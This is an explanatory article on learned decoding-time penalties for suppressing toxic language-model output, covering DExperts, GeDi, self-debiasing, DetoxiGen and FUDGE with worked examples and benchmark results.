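# Learned penalties for discouraging unwanted outputs during language model decoding

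## How does a language model choose its next token, and where can a penalty act?

Large language models write text one small unit, or token, at a time. At each step, the model scores every token that could come next, and a separate program, the decoder, uses those scores to pick one. Whoever controls the decoder can lower some of the scores to make toxic, harmful or otherwise unwanted text less likely, without retraining the model. With a learned penalty, a trained model, such as a classifier or a second language model, determines how much to lower the scores. The main alternative is a hard constraint, which rules out certain tokens or phrases entirely.

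### From scores to a token

A language model produces text in tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A token averages about four characters of English, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Advanced usage*, which splits "ChatGPT is great!" into six tokens: "Chat", "G", "PT", " is", " great" and "!". The space before a word is part of the token, which complicates any attempt to ban a word.

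A model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Given the prefix (the prompt and whatever part of the response already exists), the base model, meaning the model before anyone steers its output, computes a raw score for each of them. This score is the logit. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial for readers outside machine learning, set out the last stage of the computation. The network condenses the whole prefix into a list of numbers, h. Every token i has a list of its own, w_i, and a single extra number, b_i, both of which stay the same once training ends. The logit is then

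z_i = w_i · h + b_i

The product w_i · h is large when w_i and h are well aligned. Because h changes with the prefix, the same token can score high after one prefix and low after another.

Logits can be negative and have no fixed total, so the decoder converts them into probabilities with the softmax function. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results:

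p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

In a simplified example, the prefix is "Her new neighbour is a complete" and the vocabulary has only four tokens: "idiot", "stranger", "mystery" and "delight". If their logits are 2.30, 1.79, 1.10 and 0, their exponentials are about 10, 6, 3 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 20, gives probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Adding the same constant to all four logits would not change these probabilities, because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division.

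Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, which in this example is always "idiot". Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares this to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, one per token, with longer pieces for more probable tokens. The decoder then appends the chosen token to the prefix and repeats the process, so a single draw affects everything after it.

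Most systems reshape the distribution before drawing a token from it. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a number T. Values below 1 concentrate probability on the most probable tokens, and values above 1 spread it out. Top-p truncation keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities total at least p, discards the rest and rescales what remains. With p set at 0.9, the example keeps "idiot", "stranger" and "mystery", which total 0.95, and drops "delight". *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, explains that this has an advantage over keeping a fixed number of tokens because the group shrinks when a few tokens hold most of the probability and grows when many continuations are plausible. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) treats all such steps as "adapters", functions that transform the model's distribution before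 the decoder draws from it. A penalty is another adapter, usually applied to the logits before the softmax.

### What subtracting from a logit does

Suppose the decoder subtracts a penalty d from the logit of "idiot". This multiplies that token's exponential by e^(−d) and leaves the other three unchanged. A token's odds are its probability divided by the probability of everything else, p/(1 − p), which equals its exponential divided by the sum of the other exponentials. Subtracting d therefore multiplies the odds by e^(−d) too. For d = 2, the odds of "idiot" fall from 1 to 0.135.

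| | idiot | stranger | mystery | delight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Penalty of 2 on "idiot" | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Ban on "idiot" | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

As d grows, e^(−d) approaches zero and the middle row approaches the bottom one. A ban is therefore an infinite penalty, and programmers commonly implement it by setting the banned token's logit to minus infinity. The other three tokens keep their ratio of 6 to 3 to 1 under both the penalty and the ban.

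The effect of a finite penalty depends on the token's initial probability. A penalty of 2 lowers a probability of 0.05 to 0.007, but lowers 0.99 only to 0.93. The penalty has the least effect, proportionally, on the tokens the base model rates most probable, whereas a ban removes a token regardless of its probability.

The effect of a penalty also depends on the decoder's other settings. Under greedy decoding, a penalty on "idiot" smaller than 0.51 changes nothing, because the word still has the highest score, and any larger penalty prevents it from being chosen at this position. Top-p truncation can also turn a graded penalty into a ban. With p at 0.9, "idiot" can still be chosen after a penalty of 2, but a penalty of 3 removes it from the group of tokens that the decoder keeps. Temperature rescales the penalty if the decoder subtracts it before dividing by T, so a penalty of 2 at a temperature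 of 0.5 works like a penalty of 4.

Learned methods usually score many tokens at once. They multiply each token's probability by e raised to a strength times its learned score, then renormalise so that the total is 1 again. This operation is an exponential tilt, and the single penalty above is its simplest case. To state how far a tilt or a ban has moved the distribution, researchers use the KL divergence. With p for the base model's probabilities and q for the steered ones, it is

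KL(q ‖ p) = Σ_i q_i ln(q_i / p_i)

The value is zero when the two distributions are identical and rises as they become more different. In the example, it is 0.33 for the penalty of 2 and 0.69 for the ban. It measures only the size of the difference, so suppressing a harmless word with a probability of 0.50 would give the same value as suppressing "idiot".

### Penalties set by hand

Subtracting from logits was common before anyone applied it to safety, mostly to stop models from repeating themselves. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version of the repetition penalty that makes every token that has already appeared less likely. It divides the token's logit by a factor of typically 1.1 to 1.3 if the logit is positive, and multiplies it by that factor if the logit is negative. One drawback is that adding the same constant to every logit changes the size of the penalty, even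 though it leaves the model's original probabilities unchanged. With a factor of 1.2, the rule lowers the logit of 2.30 for "idiot" by 0.38. If all four logits were 10 higher, it would lower that logit by 2.05.

The frequency and presence penalties in OpenAI's API avoid this by subtracting from the logit. The frequency penalty subtracts a coefficient times the number of times the token has already occurred, and the presence penalty subtracts a flat amount if the token has occurred at least once. With both coefficients at 0.5, a token that has appeared three times loses 2 from its logit, as in the example. OpenAI recommends coefficients of about 0.1 to 1 and warns that values up to 2 can noticeably degrade the text.

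A caller can discourage or encourage particular words with logit bias, a number between −100 and 100 for each listed token. According to OpenAI's reference page, this number is added to the token's logit before sampling, and −100 should amount to a ban. The arithmetic supports that, since e^(−100) is about 4 × 10^(−44), but OpenAI's help page says only that the setting blocks a token "in most cases". Because the bias applies to tokens rather than words, the help page's example of keeping "time" from following "Once upon a" requires listing two tokens, one with a leading space and one without. Another example on the page tries to make recipes mention a microwave. A bias of 1 often had no effect and a bias of 10 produced the word too often, so the example uses 5.

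Developers who use a model through an outside company's service cannot always adjust these controls. In July 2025, Microsoft's documentation listed logit bias, both repetition-related penalties, temperature and top-p as unsupported for its reasoning models. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide* for Claude Opus 5, any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k (a cap on the number of candidate tokens) produces an error. Steering models like these at the level of logits is therefore largely left to the companies that run them.

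### A fixed learned penalty

Setting biases by hand requires someone to think of every token and guess a number for each. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) learned the numbers instead. Their method, VOCAB-SHIFT, steers the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model. They first scored web documents with Perspective API, a commercial detector that estimates the probability that a reader would find a text rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. They then took about 150,000 documents each from the most toxic 2% and the least toxic 2%, and trained on a balanced sample of the two sets.

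Training left GPT-2 frozen and adjusted only a table with two numbers per token, one for toxic documents and one for non-toxic documents. While GPT-2 predicted the text of a document, the program added the numbers for that document's label to the logits. A token that appeared in non-toxic documents more often than GPT-2 predicted therefore got a higher non-toxic number. To generate text, the researchers multiplied the non-toxic numbers by 3 and added them to the logits. Only differences between logits affect the token probabilities, so raising the logits of acceptable tokens penalises the others.

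The team tested this on 100,000 prompts, each the first half of a sentence from the web. GPT-2 wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for every prompt, and Perspective API scored each continuation from 0 to 1. Two measures from this test recur throughout the later literature:

- Average maximum toxicity (the paper's term is "expected maximum toxicity") takes the worst of the 25 scores for each prompt and averages these over all prompts. It describes how bad the worst output tends to be.
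- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. It describes how often something toxic gets through in 25 attempts.

Both depend heavily on the number of continuations, so figures from tests with different numbers are not comparable. A toxicity probability of 0.48 could arise if as few as 2.6% of continuations were toxic, so it does not mean that the model is toxic about half the time.

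| | Average maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Average maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| GPT-2 with VOCAB-SHIFT | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 with a word blocklist | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

The learned weights helped only a little, and on toxic prompts they did no better overall than a downloaded list of swearwords and slurs. Even this gain calls for some caution because the same detector chose the training documents and scored the results, so the method could have learned the detector's biases along with toxicity. When the researchers judged 100 GPT-2 outputs themselves, they agreed with the detector on 80% of them.

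Gehman and colleagues used perplexity to check for damage to the model. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability that a language model gave to each token that occurred. A perplexity of 18 means that the text was as hard to predict, on average, as picks from 18 equally likely tokens. VOCAB-SHIFT raised GPT-2's perplexity on held-out web text slightly, from 18.04 to 19.00. Many other studies instead compute the perplexity of the steered model's output under a separate reference model. This is only a rough measure of fluency, since dull and repetitive text can also have a low perplexity.

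The weakness of VOCAB-SHIFT is that its correction to the logit does not depend on h, the part that carries the prefix, so it only edits b_i, the constant attached to each token. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) points out that a fixed bias multiplies a token's probability, before renormalisation, by the same factor at every step and on every input. "Kill" therefore gets the same treatment in a threat as in advice on how to kill a frozen computer program. A sentence such as "people like you should go back where you came from" contains no token that deserves a penalty by itself. Raising the strength solves neither problem, because the correction still ignores the prefix.

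Gehman and colleagues also tested PPLM (plug and play language model), which does use the prefix. It uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the network's internal numbers, from which the logits are computed. Its toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts was 0.17, far below the others. But the team drew only 10 continuations per prompt and ran PPLM on a larger version of GPT-2, so part of the gap may come from these differences.

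### Two separate choices

Every method of discouraging tokens involves a judgement about what is unwanted and a way of applying it. The judgement can come from a list that people wrote or from something trained on data. It can be applied as a graded penalty, which lowers a token's odds, or as a cut-off, which removes the token. The two choices are independent, so there are four combinations.

| | Graded penalty | Cut-off |
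|---|---|---|
| **Listed by hand** | Soft phrase ban: lowers the scores of tokens that would complete a listed phrase | Token ban: gives listed tokens zero probability |
| **Learned from data** | Anti-expert: a language model trained on unwanted text, whose preferences the decoder subtracts from the base model's | Threshold filter: excludes every token whose learned score falls below a set value and leaves the others in proportion |

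VOCAB-SHIFT belongs in the same cell as the anti-expert, though an anti-expert's penalties depend on the prefix, so it can penalise a word in one sentence and not in another. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes a recent case, in which a small model trained on toxic text determines which of the base model's logits to lower. Logit bias is a listed judgement that can fall in either column, depending on whether the caller enters −2 or −100. Top-p truncation doesn't belong in the table, even though it resembles a threshold filter, because its cut-off depends on how likely a token is, not on whether anyone would object to it.

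Published comparisons often change both choices at once. On non-toxic prompts, the toxicity probability was 0.39 with VOCAB-SHIFT, which applies a learned, graded penalty, and 0.43 with the word blocklist, which bans listed words absolutely. The difference of 0.04 could come from a better choice of words to discourage, a gentler penalty, or both. Separating these effects requires a comparison within a single row or column, such as the same phrases under a soft and an absolute ban, or the same learned score used as a tilt and as a threshold.

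## How can a model trained on unwanted text supply the penalty?

An anti-expert is a language model trained on toxic text. At each step, it computes new logits from the prefix, so its probabilities estimate how toxic text would continue from that point. The decoder can then penalise the tokens to which the anti-expert assigns high probability. VOCAB-SHIFT, by contrast, uses a fixed table that does not depend on the prefix.

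### The DExperts rule

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, combined a base model with an anti-expert and an expert, which is a model trained on acceptable text. All three share a vocabulary and read the same prefix, and each produces a logit for every token. If z is the base model's logit for a token, z_plus the expert's and z_minus the anti-expert's, the new logit is

z_new = z + a(z_plus − z_minus)

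The number a sets the strength, and a = 0 gives back the base model. The effect on probabilities follows from the softmax:

e^(z_new) = e^z × (e^(z_plus) / e^(z_minus))^a

For each model, e to the power of a logit equals the token's probability times a total that is the same for every token. These totals cancel when the decoder renormalises, which leaves

P_new ∝ P × (P_plus / P_minus)^a

The rule is therefore an exponential tilt whose learned score is ln(P_plus / P_minus). A token scores zero when it has the same probability under the expert and the anti-expert, however common or rare it is.

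Liu and colleagues illustrate the idea with the prefix "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". The next word "her" points towards violence and "his" (as in "his coat") does not, although neither word belongs on a blocklist. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, with these invented probabilities:

| | her | his | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Expert | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
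| Anti-expert | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Expert divided by anti-expert | 0.33 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| Steered, a = 1 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Steered, a = 2 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.19 |

For a = 1, multiplying the base probabilities by the ratios gives 0.167, 0.75 and 0.30, and dividing by their sum gives the steered values. For a = 2, the decoder squares the ratios first. The token "a" then ends slightly below its original 0.20, even though the expert assigns it a higher probability than the anti-expert does, because "his" gains more and the probabilities must sum to 1.

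Ratios are unreliable for very unlikely tokens, because a language model estimates their probabilities poorly. Imagine a fourth, nonsensical token to which the base model gives a probability of 0.0001, the expert 0.001 and the anti-expert 0.00001. Its ratio is 100, which becomes 10,000 at a = 2, and the decoder would pick it about 30% of the time. Liu and colleagues prevent this by applying top-p truncation to the base model first and correcting only the tokens that remain. Because truncation comes before the penalty, it also cannot turn a graded penalty into a ban. However, the decoder can only choose among tokens that the base model already rated as likely, so if all of them lead to unwanted text, the penalty can only shift probability among them.

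### Classifying every candidate token at once

Another way to score a token is to estimate the probability that the text would still be acceptable with that token added. An ordinary classifier would have to run once for each candidate, which means tens of thousands of passes for every token written. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) needs only two passes. It uses one language model trained on texts that each begin with a label for the desired or undesired class. At each step, this model predicts the next token once under each label, and each pass covers the whole vocabulary.

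Bayes' rule turns these predictions into a classification. If c is the desired label, such as "non-toxic", and x_1…x_t is the text including the candidate token, then

P(c | x_1…x_t) = P(c) P(x_1…x_t | c) / Σ_c' P(c') P(x_1…x_t | c')

The sum runs over both labels. The decoder has already computed the probabilities of the earlier tokens, so it only needs the candidate's probability under each label. In practice, GeDi also raises the probability of the text under each label to a power that shrinks as the text gets longer. Krause and colleagues found that this made generation more robust across different lengths.

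Suppose the expert and anti-expert rows above are the predictions under the two labels. With a neutral prefix and no length adjustment, the probability of "non-toxic" is then 0.25 for "her", 0.71 for "his" and 0.60 for "a". GeDi raises these values to a chosen power and multiplies the base model's probabilities by the results. This is again an exponential tilt, but it depends on how the text so far is classified. If the prefix already makes "non-toxic" almost certain, nearly every candidate scores close to 1 and the penalty almost vanishes. If the prefix makes "toxic" almost certain, the scores become nearly proportional to P_plus / P_minus, as in DExperts. GeDi classifies the text only up to the candidate token and does not predict whether the whole response will be toxic.

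GeDi then applies a cut-off. It keeps tokens in order of class probability, highest first, until they hold a minimum share of the tilted distribution. It also keeps any other token whose class probability exceeds a threshold, and gives the rest zero probability. Krause and colleagues considered the tilt more important, but GeDi's published results reflect both this graded penalty and the cut-off.

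A language model with labels is not automatically a good classifier, so GeDi's training loss has two parts:

L = w × L_g + (1 − w) × L_d

L_g is the usual language-modelling loss, the average of −ln P for each token that came next, given the correct label. L_d is the average of −ln P for the correct label given the whole text, with P calculated from the Bayes formula. A weight w of 1 gives an ordinary labelled language model. Lower values gave more accurate classification but higher perplexity, and Krause and colleagues used 0.6 for their main test on controlling sentiment.

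DExperts and GeDi both compare two predictions, which removes whatever the two have in common. Krause and colleagues give the example of a guide trained on positive and negative film reviews. The guide gives "cinematic" a high probability under either label, so the comparison raises the word's probability very little. The guide can therefore make text about other subjects more positive without turning it into a film review.

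### The DExperts experiment

Liu and colleagues tested both methods on GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. They trained their expert and anti-expert on online comments that people had rated for toxicity. A comment counted as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic, and as non-toxic if none did, which gave about 160,000 toxic comments and 1.4 million non-toxic ones. They then ran the RealToxicityPrompts test on 10,000 of its non-toxic prompts, again generating 25 continuations for each. They used the larger GPT-2 XL to measure the perplexity of the output.

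| | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25 |
| Expert alone | 0.485 | 0.464 | 41 |
| GPT-2 Large, trained further on non-toxic web text | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60 |
| Anti-expert without the expert | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52 |
| DExperts, a = 2 | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32 |

DExperts cut the toxicity probability by three quarters and raised perplexity far less than GeDi did. Some of GeDi's perplexity may come from the repetition penalty in its recommended settings, which Liu and colleagues used. PPLM's toxicity probability was 0.518, barely better than the base model's, although it had been 0.17 in the test by Gehman and colleagues. Liu and colleagues retrained PPLM's classifier for the larger GPT-2, chose new settings and had the resources to run it on only 1,000 prompts. The two PPLM results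 show that a method's toxicity probability in one study is a poor predictor of its toxicity probability in another.

Human raters also found DExperts less toxic than GPT-2, but the difference was smaller. For 120 prompts, they compared continuations from DExperts with those from GPT-2, PPLM, GeDi and the model trained on non-toxic web text. Three raters judged each of the 960 pairs. They rated DExperts less toxic 10% more often than they rated GPT-2 less toxic, and found the two equally fluent. Toxic continuations can be rare even when the toxicity probability is about 0.5, so a rater who compares two single continuations will often see no toxicity in either.

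The method also needs little data. Liu and colleagues trained another expert and anti-expert on 40,960 tokens each, or about 650 comments, which took around three minutes on one graphics processor. On 1,000 prompts, this pair lowered average maximum toxicity to roughly GeDi's level. Larger training sets worked better, but a few hundred examples of a particular kind of unwanted text could be enough to build a usable anti-expert.

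The rule needs only the base model's output, so Liu and colleagues could also apply it to GPT-3 Ada, which they could access only through OpenAI's API. The API returned probabilities for the 100 most likely tokens, and applying the rule to those tokens lowered the toxicity probability from 0.515 to 0.111.

### Why the anti-expert did worse alone

To test the anti-expert without an expert, Liu and colleagues used the base model in the expert's place. Setting z_plus equal to z turns the rule into

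z_new = (1 + a)z − a × z_minus

The toxicity probability rose from 0.128 to 0.191 and perplexity from 32 to 52. The text also became more repetitive, as the number of different three-word sequences relative to the text's length fell from 0.84 to 0.73. Liu and colleagues attribute the loss of quality to a less effective contrast between the two models.

An anti-expert trained on toxic comments mostly models ordinary English, so it gives high probability to common words, punctuation and the informal style of online comments as well as to insults. Subtracting its logits lowers the scores of all of these, and the base model's logits compensate only where the two models agree. GPT-2 learned from web pages, which differ from comments in subject, length and tone, so the subtraction also penalises tokens for sounding like a comment. An expert trained on non-toxic comments shares that style, so subtracting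 the anti-expert's logits from the expert's cancels the style and leaves mainly the difference in toxicity.

The expert also strengthens the penalty. In the three-token example, removing the expert at a = 2 leaves "her" with a probability of 0.28 instead of 0.02. Using only an anti-expert was also weaker when Liu and colleagues steered sentiment. For prompts that GPT-2 always continued negatively, the full method produced positive continuations 36% of the time, compared with 4% for an anti-expert alone, although the anti-expert ran at a lower strength. Moving away from negative text evidently gives little guidance on writing positive text.

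### Penalising only the suspect tokens

Another way to protect ordinary language is to leave most tokens unpenalized. In *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) lowered a token's probability only if the unwanted-text distribution gave it a higher probability than the base model did. They obtained that distribution without a separate anti-expert, by running the base model a second time with a sentence such as "The following text contains a threat:" in front of the prefix to encourage the behaviour they wanted to avoid.

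For each token, let D be its normal probability minus its probability after this sentence. The method multiplies the normal probability by a factor and then renormalises:

- The factor is 1 if D is zero or positive.
- The factor is e^(λD) if D is negative, where λ is a strength that Schick and colleagues call the decay constant.

If the base row in the example above is the normal distribution and the anti-expert row is the prompted one, D is −0.1 for "her", 0.1 for "his" and 0 for "a". With λ at 10, the factor for "her" is e^(−1), or 0.37, and the new probabilities are 0.27, 0.44 and 0.29, in the same order. "His" and "a" have no penalty and keep their ratio of 3 to 2, which DExperts does not guarantee. When the user describes several kinds of unwanted text, the method uses the lowest D, so it penalizes a token if any one description makes that token more likely.

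Using a difference instead of a ratio has its own side effects. If the probability of a rare insult rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the insult is ten times as likely, but D is only −0.009, and a λ of 10 lowers its probability by just 9%. If the probability of a common word rises from 0.30 to 0.35, D is −0.05, and a λ of 100 almost eliminates the word. This may help explain why Schick and colleagues found their method often too aggressive with harmless words.

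They tested self-debiasing on GPT-2 XL with the 1,225 prompts in RealToxicityPrompts that most reliably provoke toxic text. The model wrote one continuation for each prompt, so these percentages are not comparable with toxicity probabilities over 25 attempts:

| | Toxic continuations | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 61.1% | 17.5 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 45.7% | 17.6 |
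| Self-debiasing, λ = 50 | 34.7% | 19.2 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 100 | 29.5% | 21.4 |

Banning 403 listed words gave 44.5%, about the same as the weakest setting of self-debiasing. Human raters found toxicity in 39.0% of GPT-2 XL's continuations of 100 prompts, and in 19.7% when self-debiasing was applied with λ at 100. Perspective API gave higher figures for the same texts, 69% and 31%, but the relative reduction was similar. The raters found the self-debiased text slightly more fluent than the unmodified model's text, despite its higher perplexity.

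Self-debiasing depends on how well the base model has learned to recognise unwanted text. When Schick and colleagues asked models whether a passage was toxic, threatening or otherwise objectionable, the smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance. GPT-2 XL agreed with Perspective API 72.7% of the time, and the largest model they tried, an 11-billion-parameter T5, agreed 87.3% of the time. The technique may suit larger models better. It is still in use. According to *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026), contrastive decoding methods, which subtract a reference model's logits, often obtain those logits by prompting the base model to misbehave.

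*Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (Park and Rudzicz, 2022) replaced the self-debiasing prompt with a trained anti-expert and kept the decay rule. For the smallest GPT-2 and the same 1,225 prompts, 38.9% of continuations were toxic without steering and 31.7% with self-debiasing. An anti-expert trained on the most toxic 5% of web documents lowered this to 29.5%, but one trained on only the most toxic 2% gave 32.0%, so training on toxic text improved little on a well-chosen prompt. The anti-expert helped more, in proportion, when Park and Rudzicz first retrained the base model on the least toxic 5% of documents. Retraining alone reduced toxic continuations to 11.2%, and adding the anti-expert trained on the most toxic 2% lowered them to 5.75%.

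Kwak, Kim and Hwang (2022), in *Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space*, also penalized only suspect tokens, but obtained both sets of predictions from one network. They froze GPT-2 and trained a small additional block that produces toxic or non-toxic logits depending on a label. The decoder starts from the non-toxic logits and lowers a token's logit only if its toxic logit is higher, in proportion to the difference.

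### DetoxiGen and the shared base model

Niu, Xiong and colleagues returned to using an anti-expert without an expert in *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding* (2024), and obtained much better results. Their method, DetoxiGen, uses the base model itself as the anti-expert, with 100 "virtual tokens" placed before the prefix. Each virtual token is a list of numbers used in place of a real token's representation. Training on the same 160,000 toxic comments adjusts these numbers until the model continues text toxically, while the model's own weights stay fixed.

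DetoxiGen subtracts probabilities instead of logits. For each token in the base model's top-p group, it computes

P_new = P + a(P − P_minus)

It then clips the results to between 0 and 1 and renormalises. Niu and colleagues chose this form because it worked better than subtracting logits in early experiments, and they set a to 5.

This rule bans many tokens outright, because P_new is zero or negative whenever P_minus is at least (1 + a)/a times P. For a = 5 that threshold is 1.2, so a token cannot appear if its probability under the toxic version is at least 20% higher than under the base model. In the three-token example, "her" falls on this boundary, and the result is 0 for "her", 0.80 for "his" and 0.20 for "a". Because DetoxiGen bans tokens whose ratio of P_minus to P is 1.2 or more and makes graded adjustments only below that, its success is not clear evidence for graded penalties.

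On 10,000 non-toxic prompts, GPT-2 Large with DetoxiGen had an average maximum toxicity of 0.254, a toxicity probability of 0.115 and a perplexity of 27.5, compared with 0.314, 0.128 and 32.4 with DExperts. Niu and colleagues list the same DExperts figures that Liu and colleagues published three years earlier, so later changes to the detector or the choice of prompts could account for part of the gap. Llama-2-7B, a stronger model from Meta, had a toxicity probability of 0.103 with DetoxiGen.

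These results show that an anti-expert can work without an expert. This is probably because a base model and a copy altered only by 100 virtual tokens make similar predictions for most ordinary English, so the subtraction includes fewer differences unrelated to toxicity. Niu and colleagues suggest something similar, having found that toxicity and perplexity were both lowest when the base model and the anti-expert had the same underlying network. But DetoxiGen differs from the version that Liu and colleagues tested in both its training method and its subtraction of probabilities, and the published comparison does not separate the effects of these two differences.

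The DExperts results only partly support the advice to match sizes. When Liu and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large with their smallest expert and anti-expert, the toxicity probability was 0.118, slightly lower than with the large pair, but perplexity rose from 32 to 38. The small pair included an expert, which may compensate for some of the mismatch between models.

In *DSCD*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the contrast within a single model. They weaken the next-token predictions of layers they associate with toxicity and strengthen those of a layer they associate with safety. This requires no separate anti-expert and no change to the model's weights.

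### Soft contrastive decoding

The soft contrastive decoding method in *Detoxification for LLM* limits the subtraction to the tokens on which a toxic model diverges most from the base model. It also adjusts the strength at every step. It first measures a distance δ between the two models' distributions and converts it into a strength between 0 and 1:

a = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ))

The strength a sets how many tokens the method penalises and scales the penalty on each. The number of tokens to penalise is a fraction a of the vocabulary, within upper and lower limits. The method selects them from the tokens that the toxic model rates as more likely than the base model does, starting with the largest difference in log probability. From each selected token's logit, it subtracts a times the absolute value of the toxic model's logit. All other logits stay unchanged. A distance of 0.1 gives a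 strength of about 0.09, so the method would penalise up to 9% of the vocabulary before applying the limits. A distance of 1 would raise that to 41%.

The selection step is better designed than the penalty. The size of the penalty depends on the toxic model's raw logit, so adding a constant to all of that model's logits would change it. The repetition penalty has the same flaw. Taking the absolute value ensures that the penalty never raises a token's logit, but it also means that a selected token with a toxic logit of −5 is penalized more than one with a toxic logit of 2, even if the second is a much clearer sign of toxicity.

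The experiments used this method to clean a training corpus. A toxic Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, trained on a collection of hate speech, steered a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model instructed to rewrite the same collection without the toxicity. The researchers then trained GPT-2 XL on the rewritten text and measured the toxicity of its continuations. The prompts came from ToxiGen, a set of statements about social groups, and the open classifier Detoxify scored the continuations, so these figures are not comparable with those from Perspective API.

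For the kinds of toxicity covered in the rewriting, GPT-2 XL's toxicity probability was 0.54 before this training. Training on text rewritten with instructions alone lowered it to 0.48, and adding soft contrastive decoding lowered it to 0.26. Perplexity was nearly the same in both cases (15.8 and 15.9), and the rewritten texts stayed equally close in meaning to the originals. The complete procedure, which also sampled several rewrites at different temperatures and kept the best, lowered the toxicity probability to 0.18, but perplexity was higher, at 21.5, and the ratio of distinct three-word sequences to text length fell from 0.46 to 0.22.

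The fall from 0.48 to 0.26 is the clearest evidence for the decoding step, but it is indirect because it comes from a second model trained on the output. The step's effect also depended on the sizes of the two models. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model in both roles, it made the text worse, and with a 7-billion-parameter base model it had almost no effect on toxicity. Niu and colleagues likewise found that detoxification weakened as the size difference grew, and results were poorest when their smallest anti-experts steered their largest models.

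## How can a penalty act before the unwanted words appear?

"People like you should" is a harmless opening that a base model could continue with "be proud" or "go back where you came from". By the time the second ending is obviously hostile, the model has already written most of the sentence. A penalty has to act earlier, on "should" or "go", which requires an estimate of how the response is likely to end. Neither DExperts nor GeDi makes such an estimate.

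### The value of a prefix

The value function, V, is the probability that the finished response will be safe if the base model continues from a given prefix without any steering. More generally, it is the expected final score, for any way of scoring complete responses. In an invented example, the prefix is "People like you" and the vocabulary has three tokens:

| | should | often | inspire |
|---|---|---|---|
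| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| V after adding the token | 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Product | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Steered | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The steered row is the product row divided by its sum, 0.67. It gives the base model's probabilities on condition that the response ends safely, which follows from Bayes' rule:

P(token | prefix, safe) = P(token | prefix) × P(safe | prefix, token) / P(safe | prefix)

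The last two terms are V after adding the token and V before adding it. The latter is the same for every candidate, so the decoder only has to multiply each token's probability by V of the extended prefix and renormalise. This is an exponential tilt with ln V as the learned score and a strength of 1. A threshold filter could also use V as its score.

Suppose the decoder picks "should". The base model would then write "go" with probability 0.60 or "be" with probability 0.40, and V is 0.10 after "go" and 0.85 after "be". The weighted average of these values is 0.40, the value of "should" in the table. Steering changes the probabilities of "go" and "be" to 0.15 and 0.85. The base model writes "should go" 30% of the time, but the steered decoder writes it only about 4.5% of the time.

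Over a whole response, the V in each step's numerator cancels the V in the next step's denominator, which leaves

P(response | prompt, safe) = P(response | prompt) × V(complete response) / V(prompt)

V is 1 for a complete response that is safe and 0 for one that is not. If V is exact, the graded penalties on individual tokens therefore combine to rule out every unsafe response, while the relative probabilities of the safe ones stay the same. Generating complete responses until one is safe would have the same effect, but Yang and Klein (2021) point out in *FUDGE* that this can be very inefficient.

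Computing V exactly is infeasible for a large language model because it requires summing over every possible continuation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 continuations of 20 tokens. Practical methods differ mainly in how they approximate this sum, and some do not really approximate it.

### Learning from how texts ended

FUDGE trains a classifier on incomplete texts. Yang and Klein took labelled texts, cut each one off at every position and gave each prefix the label of the full text. A prefix such as "People like you should" would then appear with both labels, and a classifier that minimises its errors would learn what share of the texts with that prefix ended well. During decoding, the program runs the classifier on the text so far followed by each of the base model's 200 most likely next tokens, and multiplies each token's probability by the classifier's output.

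The share that the classifier learns equals V only if the base model wrote the training texts; otherwise, the classifier learns how other writers tend to finish their texts. Yang and Klein met this condition for two of their three tasks by training on 10 million texts sampled from GPT-2 Medium, the model they were steering.

One of these tasks was to complete rhyming couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets. The second line had to have ten syllables in the right rhythm, rhyme with the first and end a sentence. GPT-2 Medium never managed this in 154 attempts, and neither did PPLM. A version of GPT-2 Medium that Yang and Klein trained further for the task succeeded 21% of the time, and FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time. One of FUDGE's lines had to rhyme with "fear". After seven syllables, "clear" would have been grammatical but too early, so the decoder added "pretty" first and reached "clear" on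 the tenth syllable. Rewarding only the next word would not have favored "pretty".

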